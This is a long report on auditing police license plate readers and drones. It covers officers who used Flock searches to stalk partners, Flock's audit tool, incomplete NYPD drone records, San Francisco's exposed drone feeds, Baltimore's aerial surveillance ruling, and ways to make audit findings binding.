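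The auditor warned that Flock's contract gave the company a perpetual right to use "aggregated" data without defining the personal information that Flock must strip from it. The auditor feared that Flock could keep some scan details for more than seven days and have to give them to other police agencies. Auditors need to read the contract as well as the logs of police searches, because the logs would not show this. In San Mateo County, only one of the 14 contracts that the grand jury reviewed included terms on compliance with California's plate-reader laws.

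| Place and year | Who checked | What they checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Secretary of State | Sample of 12 agencies | Federal border agency had access |
| Washington State, 2025 | University researchers | Logs and sharing lists obtained through records requests | Eight agencies shared with Border Patrol, which searched ten more without explicit agreement |
| Austin, 2025 | City auditor | Three police audits, 286 stop forms, contract | No unjustified stops, but some searches lacked reasons or case numbers |
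| San Francisco, 2026 | Police | Searches of the city's cameras | 299 improper searches |
| Pasadena, 2026 | Not named in press coverage | Searches during the audit period | No misuse |
| West St. Paul, 2026 | Firm hired by police | Settings, accounts, one month of sharing requests | Compliance |
| San Mateo County, 2026 | Civil grand jury | Policies, logs, contracts, police audits | Uneven audits, no current sharing outside the state |
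| New York State, 2026 | Advocacy groups | Police searches of Flock's database | Explicit immigration searches, others suspected |

Whether an audit was independent did not determine whether it found problems. San Francisco police found embarrassing problems when they audited their own system, while a hired outside auditor in West St. Paul found none. West St. Paul may simply have had no problems to find. But a self-audit that covers a year of searches can find more than an independent audit of one month. Independence matters most when the people who run the system misuse it, or when police have no reason to publish bad results.

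Many departments' own audits would not satisfy a skeptical reader. Of the 17 operators whose audits the San Mateo grand jury assessed, it rated seven strong, four partial and two weak, and the other four supplied no audit reports. Even the strong ratings call for caution, because the grand jury also told the governing bodies of four of those seven operators that their audits were insufficient to show compliance, which contradicts its own definition of "strong." Austin's comparison with six other cities found that Dallas and San Antonio did not audit their plate-reader data, and that San Antonio kept its scans for two years.

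### Officers who search for people they know

By August 2026, the Washington Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers. The accusations against 46 of them involved Flock readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The newspaper confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week.

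Marci Bakely, a Georgia woman, could not understand how her former boyfriend, the police chief of the nearby town of Braselton, always knew where she had been. He eventually told her by text message that he had used Flock. She later checked Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released through public-records requests, and found that he had searched for her car and her teenage daughter's car roughly 600 times. Many of the searches for her car were between midnight and 4 a.m. Authorities charged him with stalking and misusing a plate reader, but he died before trial.

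Anyone who counted searches by user and plate would have noticed those 600 searches. In other cases, people outside the department's management often noticed first:

| Who detected it | Case |
|---|---|
| Victims | Women in Milwaukee looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked. |
| A former partner | A woman complained to a neighboring police department about an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin. |
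| Reporters | TCPalm journalists noticed unusual patterns in logs from Pinellas County, Florida, where a deputy had allegedly searched for one woman 300 times. |
| Colleagues | Employees in Chesterfield County, Virginia, reported an investigator's searches. |
| Internal audit | Little Rock, Arkansas, police found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. |

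The Wisconsin cases come from the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, and the others come from the institute's database. According to the criminal complaint, the Menasha officer labeled his searches "welfare" checks, so his log entries would have looked like ordinary police work. He has pleaded not guilty.

Little Rock shows that a department can catch misuse quickly if someone checks for it, but elsewhere misuse went on much longer. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a deputy searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and the sheriff's office fired him only after a reporter asked about it. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, accuse an officer of running more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

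Flock says these officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 known cases equal about one user in 3,000, but that is a minimum because it counts only misuse that someone discovered. The Institute for Justice's database has dozens of entries dated August and September 2026, after the Post's report. Many describe internal audits or reporters' questions, which suggests that departments often found misuse once they looked.

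### Flock's changes and its own audit tool

Langley says misuse is inevitable and that Flock's job is to help departments catch it. Flock "actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post. The logs are strong evidence for prosecutors. In Braselton, though, the logs did not lead anyone to stop the searches until Bakely learned about Flock from the man who was following her.

Flock has added controls on searches and data sharing in stages. In early 2025 it ended nationwide sharing for California agencies, and it later removed federal agencies from statewide and national searches. In July 2025 it let departments require a case number for every search. In April 2026 it added Audit Assistance, an automated tool that scans the logs for unusual behavior. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) announced that all police customers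 must adopt both the case number requirement and Audit Assistance by the end of December. Officers can skip the case number in an emergency, but an administrator will have to review the search. Flock will also lock out users whose behavior meets its criteria for misuse until an administrator has reviewed their searches.

Only about a third of police customers had turned on Audit Assistance voluntarily. Langley said he had hoped state and local lawmakers would require such tools. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but said there was "no reason the system shouldn't have been designed that way to begin with." He argued the law should require these safeguards so that they don't depend on one company.

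Flock also cut its default retention period for plate scans from 30 days to seven. According to Flock Safety, the new default applies only to new police customers, and existing ones keep their current periods unless they choose to change. Langley justified the seven-day period by saying that when officers lack a full plate, they make more than 90 percent of their searches within a week. That figure leaves out full-plate searches, and a stalker usually has the full plate. A shorter period limits how far back an officer can look, but it would hardly have hindered the Braselton chief, who sometimes searched dozens of times a week.

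Audit Assistance looks for behavior such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. It can check every entry, which no human auditor has time to do, and Langley says its alerts have contributed to the arrests of several officers. The tool looks for activity outside a department's typical use, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), a company press release. Misuse that is common in a department may therefore not be flagged. A small-town chief who makes most of his department's searches could set the pattern that his own searches are compared with.

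The alerts go to the department's Flock administrator, who in some towns is the police chief. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* notes that many of the new features depend on customers to enforce them. A department can send alerts to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or the city manager, and record each alert and the reviewer's decision.

Flock won't disclose the criteria its tool uses to flag searches, saying that details would help officers avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but the secrecy leaves buyers unable to tell how much misuse the tool misses. A city can still test the tool. With the city's approval, and without telling Flock or the administrator who receives the alerts, internal investigators could run 50 staged searches of cars they own. Some would imitate a stalker's repeated searches, and others a single search for an outside agency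 with a believable reason. The investigators would then count how many searches the tool flagged and how long the administrator took to act. They should also count alerts about legitimate searches, because an administrator who gets too many false alerts may stop reading them.

Even a tool that passed this test could not show whether a stated reason was true or where the results went. It also could not replace an audit of Flock itself, because it cannot be expected to flag a sharing program that the company set up, such as the federal pilot in Illinois. To check for such programs, an auditor needs the sharing settings, the contract and the right to question the company's staff.

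### When drone video joins the same platform

One Flock contract in Stockton, California, covers both drones and FreeForm, the tool that searches video by description. The methods in this section work well for license plates partly because a plate is specific, so an auditor can check whether it appears in a case file or count how often one officer searched for it.

A search for "woman in a green coat near the clinic" doesn't identify a particular plate or person. It may return a dozen people, and the log may not show which one the officer wanted. An officer following an ex-partner could describe her coat one day and her bicycle the next, so no single plate would recur in the log. She would also have no way to find out, because Have I Been Flocked lets people look up a plate but not a description. To audit these searches, a city needs a log that includes the words the officer typed, the clips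 they opened and any video they saved or sent.

Access can also widen without anyone noticing. An agency allowed to search a city's plate scans should not automatically get its drone video, so the auditor should check the sharing list separately for each kind of data. The log also has to record who watches live drone feeds, because officers can watch them without running a search. Flock's new seven-day default covers plate data, so a council has to set its own limit for video.

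Once plate scans pass into another company's system, a search there may leave no entry in Flock's log. Some San Mateo County agencies use C3.ai, which joins plate scans with other surveillance data, and the county has funded a trial of a similar product from Peregrine. Both products can share data between agencies and across state lines, but the grand jury did not investigate them. An auditor should ask for a list of every system that receives plate scans or drone video, then request each system's search log.

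## Auditing flights: Baltimore, New York and San Francisco

A license plate search leaves one log entry, but a drone flight leaves several records: the dispatcher's record of the call, the purpose the pilot entered, the aircraft's position data and the camera's video. Any one of these can look fine by itself, so an auditor learns most by comparing all the records of a flight.

### Four records of one flight

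For each flight, the auditor needs to check:

- **Use policy:** Did the rules in force that day allow police to fly for this purpose?
- **Call record:** Did a call, alert or open case exist before takeoff, and did the drone go to that place?
- **Flight log:** Do the purpose, time and case number match the call?
- **Video and camera data:** Where did the camera point, whom did it follow, and did the flight help?

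An auditor can't sample a flight that nobody logged, so the auditor should first check that the list of flights is complete. Drones record their own positions from takeoff to landing, so the auditor should ask the supplier for a record of every takeoff and look for any missing from the police log.

An auditor could watch a useful sample of San Francisco's drone video in about 17 hours. *San Francisco Police Department, CA*, a tally by the crime-data company AH Datalytics, lists 7,481 flights totaling 2,105 hours in the city's log, an average of 17 minutes each. At that length, 17 hours is enough to watch 60 randomly chosen flights. If all 60 followed the rules, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all flights broke them. The auditor should also review the flights most likely to cause trouble, such as those with no case number, those logged under a catch-all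 purpose and those over protests or festivals.

Police delete video sooner than logs. San Francisco police must delete footage within 30 days if it has no value as evidence, so video of flights that found nothing is deleted first. An auditor who came once a year would see mostly the successful flights, so someone has to draw the sample every month.

### Baltimore's planes

From May to October 2020, Baltimore tried recording about 90 percent of the city from the air. A private company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, flew small planes by day with cameras that took a picture every second. Each picture covered about 32 square miles. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, paid for the trial. Persistent Surveillance Systems had also flown over Baltimore in 2016, without police telling the public.

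A person in these pictures was a dot about one pixel wide, so the pictures alone could not identify anyone. But police had linked the planes to ground cameras, plate readers and gunshot alerts. An analyst could start from the time and place of an alert, find the dots at the scene and follow them forward or backward through the day's pictures. If a person got into a car that passed a plate reader, the analyst had a plate number. If the person walked past a street camera, the analyst might have an image of their face.

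Baltimore arranged for more outside review than most cities do. New York University's Policing Project audited the program's effects on civil rights, and RAND studied whether the pictures helped solve cases. Both published their reports after the last flight, too late to change how police used the planes. RAND presented its findings as preliminary. A modest effect would have been hard to detect because the pilot lasted only six months, the planes could not record at night, and the pandemic had disrupted both crime and policing. The flights had ended by the time a federal appeals court ruled against the program in 2021.

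An auditor who examined only the planes' cameras might have concluded that they could not identify anybody. Drone programs pose the same problem when their footage appears on the same screen as data from plate readers and gunshot sensors. One way to address this is to trace how police identified an unknown person in a few finished cases, listing every system they used.

### New York's missing flight records

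New York police announced their drone program in December 2018 with 14 drones. By 2024 they listed 98, and flights had grown faster than the fleet. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024) compiled the police department's published figures, which are grouped here into broader categories.

| Deployments | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | January–September 2024 |
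|---|---|---|---|---|
| First responder | None | None | None | 1,715 |
| "Public safety, emergency, or other situation" approved by the chief | 0 | 5 | 387 | 817 |
| Training and testing | 73 | 102 | 111 | 125 |
| All specific purposes, such as searches for missing people | 46 | 29 | 66 | 214 |
| Total | 119 | 136 | 564 | 2,871 |

(The inspector general gives a total of 540 for 2023, but the categories for that year add up to 564.)

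In 2024 the two broadest categories accounted for 88 percent of deployments. One is first-responder flights, which respond to calls. The other covers any situation that the chief of department or a designee approves, and the published figures don't give the reasons for those approvals.

The use policy required one unit, the Technical Assistance Response Unit, to operate and supervise every flight. It also required a senior officer to request each flight and the unit to decide whether the request was appropriate. But the inspector general found that the Transit Bureau, the highway collision unit, the Emergency Services Unit, the Counterterrorism Division and the chief of department's office had all run their own drones. First-responder pilots listened to 911 calls and could launch without a request. In August 2024 police merged several of these operations into a Drone Team, whose commander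 reported to a deputy commissioner rather than to the chief named in the policy.

Some of this flying had an obvious safety purpose. On weekday afternoons the Transit Bureau used drones to spot young people riding on top of subway trains. Police would stop the train and show the video to the rider's parents. But the policy relied on the specialist unit to check whether each flight was proper, and the Transit Bureau's team chose its own flights.

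Police had also left several of the drones' abilities out of the policy. Some models could fly without a pilot's control, map a scene in three dimensions, carry two-way audio or see in low light. Police had six Nightingale Blackbirds, which can fly planned patrols, recharge themselves and launch in response to a security alarm, according to the manufacturer. Some of the department's DJI Matrice 300 drones had a camera that can lock onto a person or vehicle and keep it centered in the picture. The inspector general found no sign that police were using these autonomous features at the time, though the department planned to have first-responder drones fly themselves to calls.

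Another drone model could break a window to get into a building. The inspector general wanted the policy to mention this because police could use the drone in an emergency to look inside a building without a warrant. The office did not ask police to disclose a device for dropping life preservers and medical supplies, since the device collected no information.

The audit also had to establish whether police followed their policy when flying drones, but it couldn't. In May 2024 the inspector general asked for records of every drone deployment since the program began. On December 13, five days before the audit came out, police sent records of only the Transit Bureau's flights. They also supplied only two of the department's three active FAA waivers. The auditors could therefore compare the policy with the equipment, some documents and what officials told them, but not with most of the flights.

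Those records would also have shown what drones did at gunshot alerts, which were among the calls the first-responder program covered. The inspector general could have checked how many drones went to alerts that police never explained, how long they stayed and whether officers went too.

### What seven out of ten measured

The NYPD accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations in a March 2025 letter (NYPD, 2025), after rejecting nearly all of those in the office's 2022 report. It published a revised drone policy on February 4, 2026, as the city's new law required. In April, the New York City Department of Investigation counted seven recommendations as implemented and three as partly implemented (*DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police*, 2026). The revised policy still did not make clear that the specialist unit no longer supervised other units' flights.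 It also lacked a reporting structure and did not specify which units keep the video.

The NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) is more informative than the old policy. It lists the drone models and describes how they can circle a scene, fly a set route and use object recognition to follow a person or car during a pursuit, all under a pilot's supervision. The Blackbird section gives the drone's speed and cameras but omits its ability to launch in response to an alarm. Police also removed the draft's statement that their drones used no artificial intelligence or machine learning, because public comments had pointed out that these terms have no standard definitions. They could instead have defined the terms and kept the statement, which an auditor could then have tested.

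The NYPD made its drones considerably more intrusive when it began keeping their video for 39 months. Under the old policy, police kept it for 30 days unless they needed it for a legal case or records request. At the 2024 pace of about 320 deployments a month, a 39-month archive would hold video from about 12,400 deployments, compared with about 320 for a 30-day archive. The inspector general had asked police to clarify who kept the video but had not asked them to keep it longer.

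All ten recommendations concerned the wording of the policy, and none called for police to hand over the missing flight records. A department could therefore carry out all ten without showing that any flight had followed the rules. A better follow-up would also have requested complete flight records by a fixed date and kept the audit open until they arrived.

### San Francisco's open video feed

San Francisco police started with six drones in 2024 and now have 98. The department has admitted that it bought the first ones without the approval state law requires, according to DroneXL (2026). A mistake let outsiders see some of its flights in 2026. In December 2025, someone at the department appears to have created a web link to the live feeds of five Skydio drones that needed no access code and would not expire for a year. Security researchers Sam Curry and Maik Robert found the link in a public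 collection of web addresses in June. They reported it to Skydio about two days later, and it soon went offline.

By then they had saved data from about 48 hours of drone operations, which they shared with WIRED. The archive contains 20 flights, with just over three hours of color video, a similar amount of thermal video and the drones' positions along 44 miles of flight. It also includes the names and email addresses of six pilots. Software that WIRED ran on the color video detected hundreds of people and vehicles, including 34 people in a single frame over a downtown intersection, and dozens of faces were clear.

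The department's policy required pilots to keep cameras on areas necessary to the mission, limit the recording of uninvolved people and take reasonable precautions, such as turning the camera away, to avoid filming private places. The feeds ran from takeoff to landing and showed rooftops, courtyards and apartment windows. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst who watched the video, could make out furniture and a Persian carpet inside apartments.

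DroneXL praised Montgomery County, Maryland, for pointing its drones' cameras at the horizon on the way to a call, but Stanley thinks the San Francisco footage defeats the argument that this protects privacy. KQED's *Drones, Plate Readers, and AI Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that San Francisco's drones fly to incidents at about 300 to 400 feet. In a city of hills and towers, a camera looking ahead from that height sees into upper-floor windows. The horizon rule probably protects privacy better over single-story suburbs. Some departments stop recording during the trip, which keeps the video out of storage but would not have stopped anyone with the leaked link from watching live.

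Police gave WIRED the logged purposes of the flights, so it was possible to compare the video with the log.

| Logged purpose | What the drone filmed |
|---|---|
| Theft from a vehicle | One of four drones that followed a suspect across the city in an hour, until officers tackled him |
| Suspicious person in a vehicle | Two young men in a car, who parked and went to play basketball |
| Person with a gun | Mostly a man stooped on a sidewalk, apparently drunk or drugged |
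| Prowler | A young person wearing headphones on a roof |
| "Check on well-being" on one flight, missing person on another | The same visit by officers to a high-rise apartment |

These mismatches don't prove that the flights were improper. A logged purpose usually records what somebody suspected before the drone took off, and a caller can honestly mistake someone sitting on a roof for a burglar. To judge a flight, an auditor needs the original call or the officer's reason for suspicion as well as the logged purpose.

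The basketball flight shows why. The drone zoomed in through the car's open sunroof until it showed the passenger's lap and phone screen. Police logged the flight as a plainclothes investigation of a suspicious person, and WIRED linked it to a report of theft from a car. If a witness had described that car, the flight was probably part of an active criminal investigation, which the policy allowed. If an officer just thought the driver was behaving oddly, the flight is much harder to justify. Stanley wrote that he too had begun to find the men suspicious before they took out the ball.

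He also thought that many of the flights achieved nothing. Some drones flew around and returned, and a few hovered where officers were already on the scene. Police could reply that finding nothing is useful when it saves officers a trip, and a few of the flights were for training. Twenty flights by five drones are too few to judge a fleet of 98, but they justify the independent evaluation that the ACLU analyst wants, in which researchers would observe the whole operation, from the call onward, and report what share of flights were useful.

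The police called the address an "internal restricted link" that individuals had "improperly obtained and accessed" without authorization. The researchers said they had bypassed no security, and the police description is hard to accept because anyone with the address could watch. A police spokesperson told KTVU that the program had "very strong guardrails". The department also said it had tightened its sharing rules, was still investigating and had no information that anyone else had watched the feeds. That is weak reassurance, because nobody noticed the link for six months.

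An auditor could have found this problem in minutes by asking for a list of every active link, with its creator, expiry date and access code setting. Departments should produce that list every month along with the flight log.

### Which flight count is right

News reports give very different totals for San Francisco's drones.

| Count | Period | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,122 deployments | 2025 | Police report to the supervisors |
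| More than 1,400 launches | May 2024 to March 2026 | The police's 2025 report and the *San Francisco Chronicle*, as cited by WIRED |
| More than 600 flights | February 2026 | City flight log, as analyzed by a television station |
| 7,481 flights | May 16, 2024, to June 30, 2026 | City flight log, as tallied by AH Datalytics |

The television station's figure comes from *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026). If police kept flying about 600 times a month from April to June, the log had about 5,700 flights by the end of March, about four times the "more than 1,400 launches" in the same period.

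Training probably accounts for part of the gap, since police logged 274 training flights in January 2026 alone. A deployment may also mean a whole incident, whereas the log counts each aircraft separately, so the chase with four drones could be one deployment and four flights. The 1,400 figure also draws on two sources that may not count the same thing. Police could explain the gap by publishing both counts with definitions.

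The yearly report that the supervisors accepted gave the number of deployments. That number is better than the flight count for judging how often police needed a drone, but worse for judging how often a camera passed over people's homes.

Nearly 88 percent of the logged flights have a case number, and about 900 don't. Many of those could be training flights, so an auditor should exclude training flights before treating the rest as suspicious.

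New York's totals also differ. The mayor's office announced in November 2024 that drones had flown more than 4,000 missions in the past year, but the published total for January to September was 2,871 deployments. The two totals cover overlapping but different periods, and the city may also have been counting different things.

### The new drone order

While the leak was in the news, San Francisco was rewriting its rules. Police had taken public comments on a draft order from March 3 to April 15. One person asked which privacy laws officers had to follow, since the draft did not make this clear. SFPD declined the suggestion in its *DGO 10.12 Public Comment Joint Responses* (2026), replying that the order now linked to the governing rules and that the Board of Supervisors oversees privacy in police technology. Officers would have to follow the links to learn the limits.

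In September the public defender's office and its allies, who were already disputing the order's legality, also warned that it would invite invasions of privacy and discourage protest, according to 48 Hills, a local news site. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argued that drone use had outpaced the department's written policy and evaded state and local oversight. The commission amended the draft before sending it to the supervisors in October.

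Solinsky Duryea reported that the amended order bars drones for personal use and "general surveillance" and allows them for "public safety", active criminal investigations and training. Its biggest change is that officers need a warrant to use a drone explicitly to look inside a home or an enclosed private yard. Kafton (2026) reported in *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say* that critics still thought the rules did too little for privacy.

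The leaked flights offer a way to test the order. The warrant rule is an improvement, but it would probably not cover the apartments that drones filmed in passing, because the pilots were not trying to look into them. The basketball flight could still go ahead as a criminal investigation or as "public safety", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any police call. Before they vote, the supervisors could ask police to explain which of the 20 flights the order would permit, and which parts of the video it would bar pilots from recording.

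The term "public safety" also fits the department's plans. According to *New eyes in SoMa skies* (Hopkins, 2026), police intended to start a first-responder drone pilot program in the South of Market neighborhood in fall 2026. First-responder drones can go to many kinds of calls, not only the pursuits and criminal investigations that the department emphasized in 2024.

### How approved purposes widened

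In 2019, every New York drone deployment other than training fell into a category with a specific purpose, such as documenting a crash or helping with a hostage situation. Excluding training and first-responder flights, the share in these categories was 85 percent in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 21 percent in the first nine months of 2024. The rest were in the category that depends on the chief's approval. An auditor can calculate the specific-purpose share every quarter, and a sharp fall is a reason to examine the files.

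The fall in 2023 coincided with a new, widely noticed use of drones. On August 31 Kaz Daughtry, then an assistant police commissioner, said that police would send drones in response to complaints about large gatherings, including private events, over Labor Day weekend, when Brooklyn holds its Caribbean carnival celebrations. Press coverage raised concerns about surveillance, especially of mostly Black neighborhoods. Afterward Daughtry emphasized a different benefit, saying that the teams had gotten a drone over a shooting within 25 seconds.

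The policy's revision history lists an addendum on approved uses dated September 8, four days after Labor Day. The flights may still have followed the rules, because the chief could already approve other situations. But residents who read the policy's list of specific purposes would not have expected a police drone over a noisy backyard party. Police could have published the idea in the spring to get comments on it.

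San Francisco police, too, flew drones for more than the vehicle pursuits, burglaries and critical incidents that officials had cited when promoting them. Gazetteer SF found in the flight log that police had also flown them at the Pride celebrations, the Outside Lands music festival and the Dolores hill bomb, a skateboarding event. Police had logged such flights as a "command authorized special event". The festivals may well have needed crowd monitoring, but that label records that commanders approved the flights without giving their reason.

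Los Angeles promoted its first-responder drones as an emergency tool. Software engineer John Wiseman analyzed flight data and found that police flew them at least 31 times over a January 2026 protest against immigration enforcement and 32 times over a "No Kings" rally in March, according to IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*. The flights began hours before any order to disperse. Police may have been watching traffic or looking for injured people. Flight paths can't show whether officers were filming individual protesters, but the video could, so an auditor should review the footage from every protest flight.

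Chula Vista's flights to low-risk calls, such as complaints about loud music, are harder to classify. A drone that confirms a party has ended saves an officer a visit, and some residents may prefer it to a patrol car at the door. Whether these flights count as mission creep depends on what the city agreed to.

A council can make such changes visible by treating every catch-all approval as temporary. Police could fly once for a purpose the policy doesn't list, but they would have to publish the reason within a week and ask for a vote before flying for that purpose routinely.

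### What public flight portals leave out

Reporters and residents found the festival and protest flights without a subpoena or an insider because the cities had published flight data. Public portals also let police show that most flights are ordinary. Melendez and Myers found that the most common reason for a flight in San Francisco's log was a stolen vehicle, followed by robbery, burglary, reports of a person with a gun and theft from cars.

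But the San Francisco log gives the date of each flight without the takeoff time, so a reader can't tell whether the drone left before or after the call that supposedly prompted it. The log is also published late. When AH Datalytics made its tally, the newest published flight was 64 days old, so under the 30-day rule police should already have deleted any video without value as evidence. Nobody could spot a strange entry in the log in time to ask police to save such footage.

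Standardizing flight records can also hide information. Until September 2025, officers typed the reason for a flight in their own words. The SFPD then replaced the free text with a short list of values, such as "Criminal Investigation" and "Major or Critical Incidents", which it said would make the data more consistent. This made flights easier to count, but an entry like "command authorized special event" would no longer appear in that column, and a festival flight would have to go under one of the standard headings. The log has a separate field for the type of call, but it doesn't always help. The ACLU analyst found a flight categorized as a criminal investigation whose stated purpose was a well-being check. Police could keep the standard list and have officers add a sentence explaining each flight.

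A city may also have more than one portal, covering different aircraft. Some departments' portals draw on a supplier's records and show only that supplier's drones. San Francisco's open-data log includes the whole fleet, but the city also has a separate dashboard for first-responder flights, the *San Francisco PD Flight Dashboard*, where the police department assures residents that it is not using the program "to proactively seek wrongdoing". A resident might take that as a promise about every police drone, including those that plainclothes officers use to follow a car. Each portal should state which aircraft it covers and how many flights the others list.

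No portal described here routinely publishes the video, and there are good reasons not to, since footage can show victims, medical emergencies and the insides of homes. Chula Vista spent more than $1 million over four years trying to keep about 25 videos from a newspaper publisher, according to DroneXL. An independent auditor with confidential access could avoid much of that conflict by watching a random sample and publishing only the results. For each month, the portal could then show how many flights the auditor watched, how many matched their logged purpose and how many filmed people who had nothing to do with the call.

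## Making findings bind: recommendations, contracts, courts and bans

An auditor who finds that officers searched plates without a case, or that a drone filmed the wrong homes, usually can't order anyone to stop. Police can follow the auditor's recommendations, a city can refuse to pay the supplier, a judge can rule the practice unlawful, and a legislature can ban it. The later measures generally have more power to stop a practice, but they aren't necessarily faster, and some rulings and bans arrive after a program has ended.

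### Recommendations

New York's inspector general for the police reports each year on what happened to its recommendations. The New York City Department of Investigation counted 275 recommendations to police from 2015 to 2025. By early 2026, police had fully implemented 159 (58 percent), partly implemented 27, agreed in principle to another 26 that they had not yet carried out, and rejected 47 (17 percent).

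These percentages give a small wording change the same weight as a new system of checks. The office's three reports on surveillance technology show the difference.

| Report | Recommendations | Implemented | Partly implemented or agreed in principle | Rejected | Undecided or no longer relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, all policies | 15 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| May 2024, Digidog and other new tools | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
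| December 2024, drones | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 18 recommendations that police implemented concern what the published policies say. Of the four they rejected, one asked for a system to track how officers use each tool, so that the department would know whether they followed its policy and whether the tool affected protected groups unequally. Two others asked for the data-access and retention terms in suppliers' contracts, and the fourth proposed a working group with council members and advocates. The inspector general acknowledged that the law did not require the tracking system. But without that system or the contract terms, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone follows the published policies.

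Many of the changes came only after the council made them law. Before police revised their policies to meet the 2025 amendments, they rejected 11 of the 15 recommendations from 2022. They now list eight of those 11 as implemented, partly implemented or agreed in principle. The eight include a record of surveillance data given to outside agencies and regular audits of facial recognition, neither of which is in place yet. A council can therefore use an inspector general's list of rejected recommendations as a list of laws to consider.

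The California State Auditor is preparing a broader audit, *California Fusion Centers*, which will cover the state's main fusion center and two local ones but has no findings yet. It will examine who may use the centers, whether they share data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement, how they choose private data tools and whether they can show results. San Francisco police found 299 improper license plate searches run under one such center's name, and the audit could show whether that was an isolated failure. For much of the plan, including the part on federal data sharing, the auditor promises answers only "to the extent possible."

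### Refusing and ending contracts

The comptroller must register most New York City contracts before they take effect. In February 2025 Brad Lander, then the comptroller, declined to register a three-year renewal of ShotSpotter. According to the comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the company had added an option for a fourth year, which city rules did not allow, at $85,097 per square mile per year. Police had also signed the changed terms without the required legal approvals.

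Lander's office had published its critical audit of ShotSpotter the year before, but the office said the audit played no part in the refusal, because the power to register contracts covers only procedure. Police could therefore have met the objection by dropping the extra year and getting the approvals. The refusal did not require SoundThinking to change how it counts false alerts. Lander urged the police commissioner to reconsider the contract with results in mind, but this was only a recommendation.

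Elected officials can end a contract for any reason when it comes up for renewal. More than 80 US cities have canceled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts, according to Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026). Austin gave up more than 540 Flock and Axon plate readers after a campaign by over 30 organizations, the Texas Observer reported. The city auditor had found no unjustified stops but had criticized the contract's data terms. Nearby San Marcos kept its cameras but blocked additional ones.

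Audits with worse findings have taken longer to have an effect. Chicago's inspector general criticized ShotSpotter in 2021, but the city kept it until 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract. After a city cancels a contract, the same practice can return under a new supplier, as it may in Chicago, unless the council also restricts it.

Cancellation can also have drawbacks. Defenders of plate readers cite studies linking the devices to fewer car thefts, and officers who lose access may solve fewer cases. A council that doubts the evidence can renew for a short period and specify the result it wants to see, as Berkeley partly did when it extended its use of plate readers for 12 months.

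Ending the service also leaves the question of what happens to old data. After Baltimore's planes had stopped flying and police had deleted most of the pictures, an appeals court found that there was still a dispute to decide because police had kept the images useful in investigations, according to Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A contract should therefore set a deletion date and give an auditor the right to confirm that the data is gone.

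### How the Baltimore ruling works

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. Intruding on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy counts as a search. Most disputes over surveillance are about whether the police conducted a search, because they need no warrant if they did not.

For decades, judges gave little protection to movements in public. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court let police follow a car with a radio beeper because anyone could have watched it travel on public roads. The justices left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance would be different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court found that police had conducted a search when they obtained records of the phone towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, which gave his location an average of 101 times a day. The phone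 company had already logged its customers' movements, so police could pick a suspect later and reconstruct where that person had been.

Baltimore residents used *Carpenter* to challenge the city's aerial surveillance. In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four neighboring states, ruled for them by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The planes recorded everyone outdoors in daylight, and police kept the pictures for 45 days, so the court considered the archive more like phone records than an officer tailing a suspect. People appeared only as blurred dots, but police could use other techniques to identify them. It held that opening the archive was therefore a search, and that doing so without a warrant was unconstitutional.

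The judges distinguished the aerial surveillance from ordinary security cameras and from following someone for a short time. Their second step matters most for fused systems because they considered the planes' cameras together with other sources of information. Under this reasoning, a supplier cannot easily defend a sensor as anonymous if the same department can match its data with plate scans or street video.

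The ruling came about eight months after the last flight, too late to prevent six months of filming. It stopped police from using the remaining pictures without a warrant, and it binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

### The case for looking without a warrant

Judges who side with police start from the principle that officers may look at whatever the public could see. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers in a plane 1,000 feet up spotted marijuana in a fenced yard. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet saw marijuana through gaps in a greenhouse roof. The Supreme Court found no search in either case. Police drones often fly at 200 to 400 feet, where hobbyists may also fly them, so a police lawyer can argue that a drone differs from a helicopter only in cost.

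The first three judges to hear the Baltimore appeal accepted a similar argument by two votes to one. The program followed blurred dots near the scenes of particular violent crimes, and they concluded that such "short-term surveillance" of public movements invaded no privacy, according to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021). Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who wrote that opinion, dissented when the full court later ruled against the program, arguing that communities need room to experiment with solutions to their own problems. Judge Paul Niemeyer called the full court's decision the most stunning judicial overreach of his 31 years on the court, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*.

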